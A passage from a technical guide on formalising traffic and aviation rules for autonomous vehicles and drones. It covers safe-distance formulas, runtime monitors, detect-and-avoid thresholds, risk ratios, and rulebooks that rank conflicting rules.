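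The rule was still in use after the project it came from ended. *SanDRA* (2025) rewrites it in a simpler temporal logic and applies it to driving decisions made with a large language model.

### Set the numbers

Maierhofer and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, the tested vehicle's braking at 10 m/s² and other vehicles' braking at 10.5 m/s². Under the same law and formula, these values give a safe distance of about 11 m at 30 m/s, less than a quarter of the 48.75 m worked out above.

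Such values might suit a computer that reacts quickly in a car with excellent brakes on a dry road, but they would not suit a human driver or a laden truck in the rain. The team lists them as user-defined, which is fair in research. In an application for approval, however, the manufacturer would choose them, and every metre cut from the safe distance makes the rule easier to pass. The register should record the source of each number, such as a braking test at full load, and whether the value changes when the road is wet.

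The team ran its rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Even with those lenient numbers, only 62.92% of vehicles kept the safe distance throughout. About 78% kept to the speed limits, and about 37% obeyed every rule tested. A truck that conforms to section 4(1) will therefore leave gaps that many German drivers would not, and some drivers will move into those gaps, so the cut-in exception may come up every few minutes.

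Three of the other rules, including the ban on reversing and U-turns, scored 100%. This shows little, because nobody in the recordings reversed, made a U-turn or had to form an emergency lane, and an "if A then B" formula counts as true whenever A is false. A maker who reports that its truck never broke a rule should also report how often the rule applied.

### Run the formula as a monitor

A *runtime monitor* is software that works out the four facts from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles at each moment, then evaluates the formula. In an invented example, a car cuts in 20 m ahead of a follower when both are doing 30 m/s, then holds its speed. The follower reacts after one second and brakes gently at 2 m/s². The follower's safe distance shrinks as it slows, because the formula uses its current speed.

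| Time since cut-in began | Follower's speed | Gap | Required gap | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m | 48.75 m | Exempt |
| 2 s | 28 m/s | 21 m | 37.08 m | Exempt |
| 3 s | 26 m/s | 24 m | 26.08 m | Exempt |
| 3.1 s | 25.8 m/s | 24.41 m | 25.02 m | Violation |
| 3.2 s | 25.6 m/s | 24.84 m | 23.96 m | Satisfied |
| 4 s | 24 m/s | 29 m | 15.75 m | Satisfied |

The follower's gap is too short for less than a fifth of a second, and by at most about 2.1 m. Because G means "at every moment", the whole drive still fails the rule, just as it would if the follower had tailgated for an hour. A monitor that sampled once a second would have missed the violation, so the specification should also state the sampling rate.

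*Signal temporal logic* measures such cases better. It assigns a number to how far a rule is satisfied or violated, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. Here the number could be the actual gap minus the required gap, about −0.6 m at 3.1 seconds and +13.25 m at 4 seconds. An authority could then treat a brief shortfall differently from a dangerous one. It would have to decide how large a shortfall to tolerate, which is again a legal question.

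A monitor of this kind checks what has already happened, but *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks ahead. It starts from the current scene, branches wherever the vehicle has a choice of action, and checks each branch separately. In the paper's example, a car at 5 m/s is about to enter either of two lanes. Each lane has a vehicle 5.5 m ahead, bumper to bumper, moving at 5 m/s in the left lane and 2 m/s in the right. The rule is that a collision must be more than two seconds away if all vehicles move as forecast. In the right lane, the car closes the gap at 3 m/s and would hit the vehicle ahead in about 1.8 seconds, so that branch fails. The left branch passes because the gap never closes.

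*Time to collision* is a different test from the two-second following rule, although both use two seconds. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 5 m between them are not closing, so they would pass the time-to-collision test indefinitely, but they would still crash if the leader stopped suddenly. The German rule assumes that the leader may brake as hard as it can at any moment, whereas *MakSafe* in its current form assumes that other vehicles keep their present acceleration. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that their verdicts hold only under this forecast. The check takes well under a millisecond and is useful for choosing between manoeuvres, but a manufacturer could not use the time-to-collision rule to prove that a car keeps a sufficient distance. The same framework could probably express a rule that would prove it.

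### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known alternative to formalising a statute came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the "duty of care" in the law of civil wrongs, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident. The car may still be in one, since a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

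Its safe distance resembles the German one, with a more pessimistic assumption about the follower. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets the formula out. During its response time the follower may still be accelerating, at up to some rate *a*, so it covers *vt* + ½*at*² and is travelling at *v* + *at* when it starts to brake. The required gap becomes

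*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*.

If *a* is 2 m/s² and the other numbers stay as before, the follower covers 31 m before braking and then needs 85.33 m to stop from 32 m/s, so the required gap is 60.08 m instead of 48.75 m. A car that was speeding up with a gap of 49 m when the leader braked would satisfy the simpler formula but still hit the leader. The simpler formula is adequate only if the vehicle never accelerates near the limit, which the maker would have to show.

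When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response", which in this case means braking at no less than a stated rate. Whichever party fails to respond properly is to blame for any collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the model formally, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) combined RSS with temporal logic, using the RSS distance to define dangerous motorway situations from an international testing standard.

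Whether RSS counts as conformance to law is disputed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation that agrees with how people understand the duty of care. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in a later paper on rules for intersections, object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. They are right about the text, since no legislature enacted the formula. But the German statute does not supply a reaction time or a braking rate either, so the two approaches are closer on the numbers than the objection suggests. The Mobileye team at least said openly that regulators would have to help settle the values. For the truck's maker, RSS fits best in the part of the safety case about not causing collisions, and section 4(1) needs its own entry.

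### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicting rules

The distance rule is among the easier ones because it depends on speeds and lengths. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, 2021) describe a "semantic normative gap" between the precise technical rules that manufacturers follow, such as those on brakes, and the vague rules addressed to drivers, such as to take reasonable care. Both kinds of rule apply to a driverless vehicle. They single out an earlier attempt to deal with this, Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law, which examined vague terms, exceptions and conflicts between rules.

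Most Dutch traffic rules are concrete, because drivers could not coordinate otherwise, but a few are vague. For example, drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, is even vaguer. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when obeying that rule would be dangerous. Strictly, then, every formula for a Dutch traffic rule has an unwritten exception for cases where following the rule would cause danger.

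Prakken suggests that a maker can deal with a vague term without capturing its whole meaning. The maker needs only a policy that satisfies the term, ideally one that industry and government have agreed on as a standard. A truck that always stays 100 m behind the vehicle ahead keeps a sufficient distance on almost any reading, so nobody has to find the exact distance at which a court would convict. But the truck would drive more slowly and awkwardly. Under the UN rules it could also violate the ban on unreasonable disruption to traffic, so makers cannot resolve the vagueness in every rule by being cautious about one.

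Exceptions are easier to encode when the law lists them. Dutch drivers need not keep to the rightmost lane in a motorway traffic jam, and must leave it if a police officer tells them to. A programmer can store the general rule and the exceptions separately, with an order of priority, or write the exceptions into the rule, as in "if driving on a public road, and no exception applies, keep right". Neither method handles exceptions that nobody foresaw. The cut-in clause in the German formula uses the second method, which makes the rule easier to test on its own, but someone has to revise it whenever the law adds an exception.

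Dutch law also settles most conflicts between rules, with a ranking much like the one in the British Highway Code, and where several speed limits conflict, the lowest applies. The Supreme Court had to settle one conflict, and held in 2002 that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way regardless of the other priority rules. A programmer working only from the statute would have missed that. If neither statute nor court supplies an order, the maker has to rank the rules itself.

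### Translate the law with language models

Translating rules by hand is slow and must be redone when the law changes, so researchers have turned to large language models, first to find which provisions apply in a given situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and defined 227 tags for traffic situations, covering road type, signs, weather, other road users and the like. They then used a small language model, with a short learned prompt for each tag, to determine whether each provision involved that tag.

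They scored the answers by F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of assigned tags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct tags that the model found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are. When the researchers simply asked the model, recall was 0.956 but precision was 0.193: it found nearly every correct tag by assigning far too many. A provision that mentioned traffic lights, for example, would often get the tag for an intersection as well. The best of the existing methods, which looked up passages in a reference document, scored an F1 of 0.513. The new method reached 0.804, with a recall of 0.953 and a precision of 0.763. (Those two averages would give 0.85, so the researchers presumably averaged F1 scores calculated separately.)

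Nearly a quarter of the assigned tags were still wrong. The system retrieves a provision only when the current scene has all of that provision's tags, so a false tag can stop it from retrieving a law that applies. If the distance rule wrongly carried the tag "motorway", for example, the system would not retrieve it on a country road. A missing tag makes the system apply a law too widely. Failing to retrieve a law that applies is usually the worse mistake for a safety check, and low precision causes it.

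The model then wrote what a vehicle must and must not do in 896 combinations of conditions. Its word-overlap scores against human-written requirements were 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, roughly double those of the best alternatives. Word overlap is a weak test of legal accuracy because a sentence that gives the wrong distance can match the right one in every other word. Jian and colleagues also ran the system as a live monitor in a field test of 20 vehicles.

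Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) went as far as executable code in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. Their target was Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The material was 20 rules that German courts had drawn from a single road marking, the solid white line. Their prompt takes a language model through four stages:

- identify who must do what, under which conditions and with what exceptions;
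- describe the scene, including facts the rule leaves out;
- map the description to logical terms;
- write the code in a standard format, with an explanation.

For the rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line, the second stage adds what any driver would assume: the road has two lanes, their traffic runs in opposite directions, and the line lies between them. The method got 15 of the 20 rules right. Asking for Prolog directly, with 19 worked examples, got 12 right, and starting from a simplified form of English got 11. The lead of three is encouraging, but with so few rules it could easily shrink on other material. All the methods failed on the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line; the code did not connect the narrow lane with the ban.

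These systems reduce some of the difficulties in Dutch law. They save much of the labour of finding provisions and filling in unstated facts, and they handle many exceptions that the text spells out. They are less reliable about precedence. Zin and colleagues found that the code often didn't specify which of two conflicting rules should take priority. The systems also tended to translate "Stop until the light turns green" as a permanent ban, partly because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators like those in the distance formula. Both teams used models far weaker than the best of late 2026, so these error rates will probably fall.

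When a rule used a vague term such as "safe distance", the model typically produced a condition with that name and no number in it. This translation is faithful, but a monitor cannot check it. A stronger model could suggest a figure from case law or braking data, but section 4(1) does not contain one. The truck's maker can let a language model draft the formulas and have a lawyer check the plain-language versions. The reaction time and braking rates should go to the authority along with the test scenarios, because they determine whether the same truck passes or fails on the same road.

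## Replace a human judgement in a rule with a measured quantity

German law ties "sufficient distance" to stopping in time, which engineers can calculate. American aviation law is less specific. It requires pilots to keep "well clear" of other aircraft, and they judge what that means by looking out of the window. A drone has no pilot on board, so American agencies, researchers and companies have replaced the pilot's judgement with sensors and numbers. The aviation groups agreed on their numbers and published them as a standard, whereas the truck's maker picks its own reaction time and braking rates.

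### What the rule asks of a pilot

Section 91.113 of the federal aviation regulations, as eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* gives it for July 2026, covers three common encounters between aircraft of the same category:

- *Head-on*: both pilots turn right.
- *Converging*: the aircraft on the other's right has the right of way.
- *Overtaking*: the aircraft in front has the right of way, and the overtaking pilot turns right to pass well clear.

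When two aircraft are in different categories, the less manoeuvrable one usually has right of way, so a balloon has priority over everything else and a glider over powered aircraft. A separate rule, eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, requires small drones to yield to all aircraft, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed giving some drones priority.

In all these encounters, everyone operating an aircraft must keep watch whenever the weather permits so as to "see and avoid" others, even when flying on instruments, and a pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The rule gives no distance for "well clear". Hardy, Jack and Hoffler write in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations* that, with a pilot on board, its meaning depends on that pilot's ability, judgement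 and preferences.

A drone operator can have people watch for other aircraft from a chase plane or the ground, or can fly only in airspace closed to others. All of these options limit where the drone can go. The alternative is *detect and avoid*, in which sensors and software watch for other aircraft in place of a pilot. The drone receives the positions of *cooperative* aircraft from equipment they carry, but has to find *non-cooperative* ones with its own radar or cameras. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) divides the task into two functions. One adjusts the flight path early so that the drone remains well clear, and the other prevents a collision as a last resort.

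### Three thresholds for "well clear"

The American standards body RTCA published its standard for these systems, DO-365, in 2017. The current edition, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), excludes small drones flying below 400 feet. Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, set out the definition of a loss of well clear. It happens when three conditions hold at the same moment:

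- the aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically;
- they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally if both kept their speed and heading;
- *modified tau*, an estimate of the time left before they are closest, is 35 seconds or less.

*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives the same three values for cooperative aircraft en route (away from airports). A violation requires all three conditions, so a drone may pass 500 feet below another aircraft, or approach it quickly on a path that will miss it by a mile.

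Plain *tau* is the same measure as time to collision for cars, distance divided by closing speed, and it has the same weakness when one aircraft closely follows another at nearly the same speed. Suppose a drone is 0.7 nautical miles behind a light aircraft and gaining on it at 10 knots. Tau is 252 seconds, but if the aircraft ahead turned back, the drone would have almost no time to react. The designers of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, therefore modified the formula. For two aircraft a distance *r* apart and closing at speed *c*,

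modified tau = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *c*),

where *D* is a protected radius, which the well-clear definition sets at 4,000 feet, or 0.658 nautical miles. Inside that radius, modified tau counts as zero. For the drone behind the light aircraft it is 29 seconds, which is within the limit.

In a head-on encounter the two versions differ less, but the difference can still decide the verdict. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 300 knots:

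| Distance apart | Plain tau | Modified tau | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 nautical miles | 48 s | 46.7 s | Well clear |
| 3.1 nautical miles | 37.2 s | 35.5 s | Well clear |
| 3 nautical miles | 36 s | 34.3 s | Well clear lost |
| 1 nautical mile | 12 s | 6.8 s | Well clear lost |

At 3 nautical miles the aircraft have been too close for less than a second, and plain tau would still have passed them.

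The drone can escape by changing the projected miss distance, even before it is 4,000 feet to one side. If both aircraft flew at 150 knots and the drone could turn instantly, it would need to turn about 19 degrees at 4 nautical miles, or about 25 degrees at 3.06 nautical miles, where the limit falls. Real aircraft take time to turn, so the software has to warn the remote pilot well before the drone reaches that limit.

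### Where the numbers came from

A research panel coordinated studies by NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force that compared several candidate definitions. The panel then recommended one to RTCA and the FAA and revised it after their comments. According to Hardy and colleagues, existing equipment and procedures limited the size of the protected volume. It had to be large enough that a drone outside it would not set off TCAS instructions in an airliner, but small enough not to interfere with air traffic controllers.

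The lower limit has little to do with what a pilot would call well clear, and it no longer applies when the other aircraft has no transponder, because TCAS cannot detect it. Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, therefore tried four smaller definitions, with miss distances from 1,500 to 2,500 feet. Their two main candidates met a target of 5%, which NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) gives as the chance that a loss of well clear leads to a *near mid-air collision* if nobody takes avoiding action. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

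Chen and colleagues simulated a million encounters for each of two classes of drone. None of the smaller volumes led to significantly more near mid-air collisions than the 4,000-foot one. The researchers preferred a cylinder 2,200 feet in radius with no time threshold, because its alerts worked better. But they gave the drones perfect knowledge of other aircraft's positions. This favours a small volume, because a drone with poor sensors needs more room for error.

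The choice also determines how large a radar the drone must carry. Hardy and colleagues simulated a drone that meets another aircraft head-on and turns away at 3 degrees per second. With the DO-365 thresholds, the drone had to start turning at least 3.38 nautical miles away, even at its most favourable speed. With a threshold of 1,500 feet and no time threshold, it could wait until it was 1.52 nautical miles away.

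AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that researchers arrived at separate figures for small drones, 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, after millions of simulated encounters. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) takes the same 2,000 feet from DO-396, the standard for small drones. "Well clear" in section 91.113 therefore corresponds to several distances, depending on the drone and the equipment on the aircraft it meets. Pilots' judgements vary too, but an applicant has to say which definition its evidence uses.

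### What a risk ratio measures

Staying outside a volume is only a means of avoiding collisions. To find out how well a system does that, engineers simulate the same encounters with and without it, and compute

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with avoidance) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk. A ratio above 1 would mean the system increases the risk, which is possible because an avoiding manoeuvre can put an aircraft in the way of one that would have missed it.

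The standards body ASTM requires a ratio of 0.30 for small drones meeting crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. According to the introduction to RTCA's standard, committee members worried during its original development about the lack of a top-level performance requirement and about how safe the systems would be compared with human pilots. The FAA set up an internal safety panel in response. An applicant should therefore check whether its standard sets a target for the whole system or only for the parts.

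*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone to choose which way to steer to avoid another aircraft. The drone can reliably detect other aircraft only within a kilometre, so it has seconds to act. The simpler method steers directly away from where the other aircraft is predicted to be at its closest. The second method allows for the fact that cameras measure direction well but distance badly. Errors in distance tend to spread the predicted position across the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel, so this method steers the drone out of that plane.

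Without any manoeuvre, 980 of 10,000 simulated encounters ended in a collision. The simpler method reduced this to 81 (a risk ratio of 8.3%), and the alternative reduced it to 34 (3.5%). The simpler method also caused 48 collisions that would not otherwise have happened, while the alternative caused 9.

Hot-air balloons make both ratios look better. They accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions without a manoeuvre, and the drone avoided all but one of those 566. Without the balloons, the ratios rise to 19.3% and 8.0%. Callari and colleagues therefore give results for each type of aircraft, and an authority should ask for results based on the mix of aircraft that fly where the drone will work. The ranking depends on having 30 metres of free space in every direction. When the team halved the vertical space, the simpler method did better, at 8.8% against 12.7%.

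None of these figures can be compared with ASTM's 0.30, because Callari and colleagues counted a collision for most aircraft only when the other aircraft came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically. That space is far smaller than the one used to define a near mid-air collision.

Researchers use flight tests for narrower questions because nobody can safely fly thousands of near-collisions. NASA test pilots flew 33 planned runs over Long Island Sound with ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system for rotorcraft, and never overrode its instructions. The runs show that pilots would accept the guidance, but they are far too few to establish a risk ratio.

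### How well pilots see

The standard for comparison is a human pilot, and human pilots often miss other aircraft. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for each other. In their model, the rate at which a pilot spots another aircraft is

*β* × (*A*/*r*²) × e^(−2.996*r*/*R*) per second,

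where *A* is the visible area of the aircraft, *r* its distance, *R* the visibility and *β* a measure of how effectively pilots search, taken from flight tests.

A Cessna 172 seen from the front has a visible area of 110 square feet. With visibility of 3 nautical miles and the original flight-test value of *β*, 17,000, a pilot has about a 2% chance per second of spotting it from 1 nautical mile away. In a head-on approach at a closing speed of 200 knots, the cumulative chance that the pilot has spotted it by that distance is only about 13%, and the aircraft are 18 seconds from collision. Underhill and colleagues allow 10 seconds for the pilot to react and the aircraft to respond.

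Two pilots looking for each other do better, and many encounters are slower. In visibility close to the legal minimum, the simulated pairs had risk ratios between 0.004 and 0.24. Even these results overstate how well pilots do, because the flight-test subjects probably searched harder than pilots usually do, and the software had the other aircraft's exact position and speed once a simulated pilot had seen it.

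ASTM's limit of 0.30 for a drone is looser than every value in that range. Underhill and colleagues defend it by comparing the chances of an actual collision. They estimate that a near mid-air collision becomes a real one 2.5% of the time between two crewed aircraft, but only 0.06% to 0.1% of the time between a small drone and a crewed aircraft, because of the drone's size. Multiplying these figures by the risk ratios gives a collision chance of 0.018% to 0.03% for the drone and 0.01% to 0.6% for the pilots. They conclude that the ASTM limit is at least as safe as current practice.

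That seems reasonable for small drones, but it depends on their size, not on how well they detect traffic. With the same risk ratio of 0.30 and the 2.5% figure, a drone as large as a light aircraft would have a 0.75% chance of collision, higher than that of any simulated pilot. Its maker would need a much lower risk ratio to make the same claim.

Small size also makes a drone hard to see. In an experiment reported by Oklahoma State University (2019), pilots approaching a runway failed to see a quadcopter in 28 of 40 close encounters. They spotted 9 of 18 moving drones but only 3 of 22 hovering ones, at an average distance of about 650 feet. An aircraft flying at 70 knots covers that distance in less than 6 seconds.

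ASSURE (2021), an FAA-funded university research group, points out that right-of-way rules rest on "see and be seen" and recommends updating them for detect and avoid. When two pilots fly towards each other, either may notice the other and turn. If one aircraft is a small drone instead, the other pilot will often do nothing, so the drone has to do nearly all the avoiding. A drone that only matched one pilot's eyesight would therefore make the encounter less safe than one between two pilots.

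### Right of way in the last minute

Whether these systems follow the right-of-way rules depends on how much time is left before a possible collision. At the well-clear stage, according to EUROCAE, a remote pilot flying under instrument rules coordinates with air traffic control and may use the right-of-way rules. Once a collision threatens, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to make or avoid a particular manoeuvre. On airliners these instructions are vertical, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). If both aircraft carry the equipment, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, without needing to work out which is on the other's right.

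The right-of-way rules arguably still come first. Underhill and colleagues treat an emergency manoeuvre as a sign that someone has already failed to give way. On that view, the collision-avoidance system is dealing with the results of a breach, not breaking the convention itself.

The delivery drone shows the limits of that defence, because its sensors detect other aircraft too late for an earlier stage. The better of its two methods contains no right-of-way rule. When the drone and another aircraft approach almost exactly head-on, the drone moves up or down, although section 91.113 requires both pilots to turn right. This is probably the safer choice. The rule works when each pilot sees the other and expects a right turn, but a pilot who has not seen the drone will stay on course. If the pilot has seen the drone and turns right, that turn will not cause a collision.

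A departure to the left would be worse, because in a head-on encounter a drone that turns left and a pilot who correctly turns right move towards the same side. Chen and colleagues programmed their simulated remote pilot to turn left whenever the guidance did not favour a direction, because people in experiments had tended to do so. An examiner should look for such defaults, since they can contradict a rule without anyone deciding to break it.

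### Two instructions at once over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

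Either source of instructions would have separated them if both crews had followed it:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing follows the controller and stays level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Separated | Separated |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Separated |

Each crew was obeying a recognised authority, so checking either crew's conduct against the instructions it followed would have found nothing wrong. But the crews had no shared understanding of which authority took priority. German investigators later found that the international rules on such systems were incomplete and partly contradictory.

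International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards now require crews to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A few warnings, such as those about stalling or hitting the ground, take precedence over the advisory. But EUROCAE notes that controllers typically don't know about an advisory until the crew tells them by radio. A controller can therefore still give a contrary instruction, and safety depends on both crews remembering to follow the advisory instead.

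Drones could recreate the problem by moving vertically while an airliner's TCAS is issuing an instruction to climb or descend. An earlier simulation study found that uncoordinated changes of more than 500 feet per minute in a drone's vertical speed made near mid-air collisions more likely. Thipphavong and colleagues used 1.3 million simulated encounters to decide when to restrict such movements. RTCA accepted their recommendation, which applies when the aircraft are less than 50 seconds from their closest approach and either less than 50 seconds from reaching the same altitude or within 800 feet of each other vertically. The drone's system then gives no altitude guidance and suggests no vertical speed change of more than 500 feet per minute, unless the drone has received coordination data from the other aircraft.

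This solution leaves the airliner's convention unchanged and makes the drone work around it. The drone loses some of its options, but no airline has to retrain its crews. The solution matters less for a delivery drone close to the ground, because TCAS gives no resolution advisories to aircraft below 1,000 feet.

### ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to replace TCAS. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is the furthest along. The FAA permits it in American airspace, and ICAO adopted provisions for it after simulations in which it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%. ACAS Xu is for larger drones, ACAS sXu for small ones and ACAS Xr for rotorcraft.

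The ACAS Xu standard dates from December 2020 and was still current in mid-2026. It covers both remaining well clear and avoiding collisions, and lets the system order turns as well as climbs and descents. Regulators have moved more slowly. In November 2024 the FAA still described systems that combine vertical and horizontal advisories as in development, and its guidance on using collision-avoidance systems excluded those for uncrewed aircraft.

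DO-365 provides for a warning, with suggested manoeuvres, when an aircraft is about to lose well clear. The remote pilot may still apply the right-of-way rules in section 91.113 at that stage. ACAS Xu merges the warning with the collision-avoidance order into a single resolution advisory. This simplifies the pilot's display but leaves less room to apply those rules once the warning comes.

The standard is attractive for certification mainly because it specifies the algorithm itself, in the Julia programming language, along with a suite of test encounters and expected results. A manufacturer can show conformance by matching those results, so an authority does not have to judge a new theory of avoidance for every product. The validated version covers only en-route airspace. The standard also includes optional changes, such as making the alerts more or less sensitive, but its tests do not cover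 them, so a manufacturer that uses one must make its own safety case.

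## Decide when the machine may depart from a rule

Amazon's delivery drone is probably safer because it departs from the head-on rule. Any maker will meet cases like this and has to decide beforehand which departures to allow. When two rules conflict, or when obeying a rule would be dangerous, the maker needs to rank one requirement above another. A ranking doesn't settle what the machine should do when it could safely obey a written rule that most people don't follow, because nothing forces it to choose between requirements.

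### Rank the rules that conflict

Engineers at the driverless-car company nuTonomy proposed ranking rules by priority in a *rulebook* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*). Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it scores better.

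If the rules are ranked in a single list from most to least important, the software compares two options on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if the options tie.

Suppose a van has broken down in the delivery truck's lane, beside a solid line. The truck can wait behind the van, cross the line to pass with plenty of room, or stay in its lane and pass too closely.

| | Keep clear of obstacles | Do not cross the line | Do not obstruct traffic |
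| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Wait** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cross with ample clearance** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Squeeze past** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each option breaks exactly one rule, so the truck always breaks whichever rule ranks lowest. If clearance ranks first, squeezing past is ruled out and the other two options tie. If the line ranks second, the truck waits until somebody moves the van, and the rule about obstructing traffic never affects the choice. If those two rules change places, the truck crosses the line. If clearance ranks last, the truck squeezes past.

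Censi and colleagues ran a similar case on the planning software of a test car. They ranked the rule against being blocked highest, so the planner never chose to wait. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, and stayed in the lane but left too little clearance when the order was reversed.

Waymo appears to have settled the same conflict by letting its cars cross the line. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, told the Wall Street Journal that drivers should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, and that a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars now do the same.

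A truck that ranks avoiding obstruction above not crossing the line would also wrongly pull out to overtake a queue at a red light. A sensible remedy is to count a delay as obstruction only after, say, 30 seconds, and only when the vehicle ahead is not waiting for traffic. The truck would then wait behind a van that was about to leave, and cross the line only if the van stayed. But the software still has to recognise what is blocking the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* describes a Waymo that edged towards a gap in the traffic break on Highway 280, which would have been the right thing to do if the obstruction had been a parked van.

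### Set the scores

The way a rule measures violations can matter as much as its rank. Censi and colleagues use a 45 km/h speed limit as an example. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to break the limit has no reason to break it by less. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. If one option has the car speeding for 4 seconds with a peak of 50 km/h, and another for 2 seconds with a peak of 60 km/h, the second is better on time alone (2 against 4), but the first is better when time is multiplied by the excess (20 against 30).

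A strict order of rules also works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose crossing the line has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an oncoming car hidden by the van, and waiting has none. If avoiding collisions ranks first and its score is the probability of a collision, the truck will wait no matter how the maker orders the other rules. The maker has to set a level of risk below which the score counts as zero. That threshold determines whether the truck ever moves, so it belongs in the safety case.

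Adding up weighted penalties would avoid this problem, because a large delay could then outweigh a tiny risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats weighting as the case in which all rules have equal rank. But enough small gains in speed or comfort could also outweigh a serious risk, which the strict order prevents.

### Decide who sets the order

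A rulebook can leave two rules unranked. In the van example, if the maker ranks neither clearance nor the line above the other, the planning software may either cross the line or squeeze past the van. Censi and colleagues see this as useful freedom for the developer. An examiner should ask for a list of the unranked pairs, because nobody has agreed how to settle those conflicts.

The list could be long. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, but the team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, which makes 19,900 pairs of rules. The team proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups, few enough for an authority to go through. It also argued that the priorities concerning safety and liability belong in national or global regulation after public debate, and that engineers should not choose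 them.

One order of rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, allows an order for an ambulance on duty that places progress above road rules, so that it may drive against the traffic. It also includes an algorithm that starts from a default order and swaps groups of rules until the results best match the preferences of human judges. This avoids arguments over the order, but the order then depends on who the judges were. If they all drive and none cycles, their preferences may well put too little weight on clearance.

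### Depart from a rule to avoid harm

A conflict between a rule and safety looks easier, because safety ranks highest. If a vehicle is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and the opposite lane is empty, it should cross a double line to avoid a crash, and few people would object.

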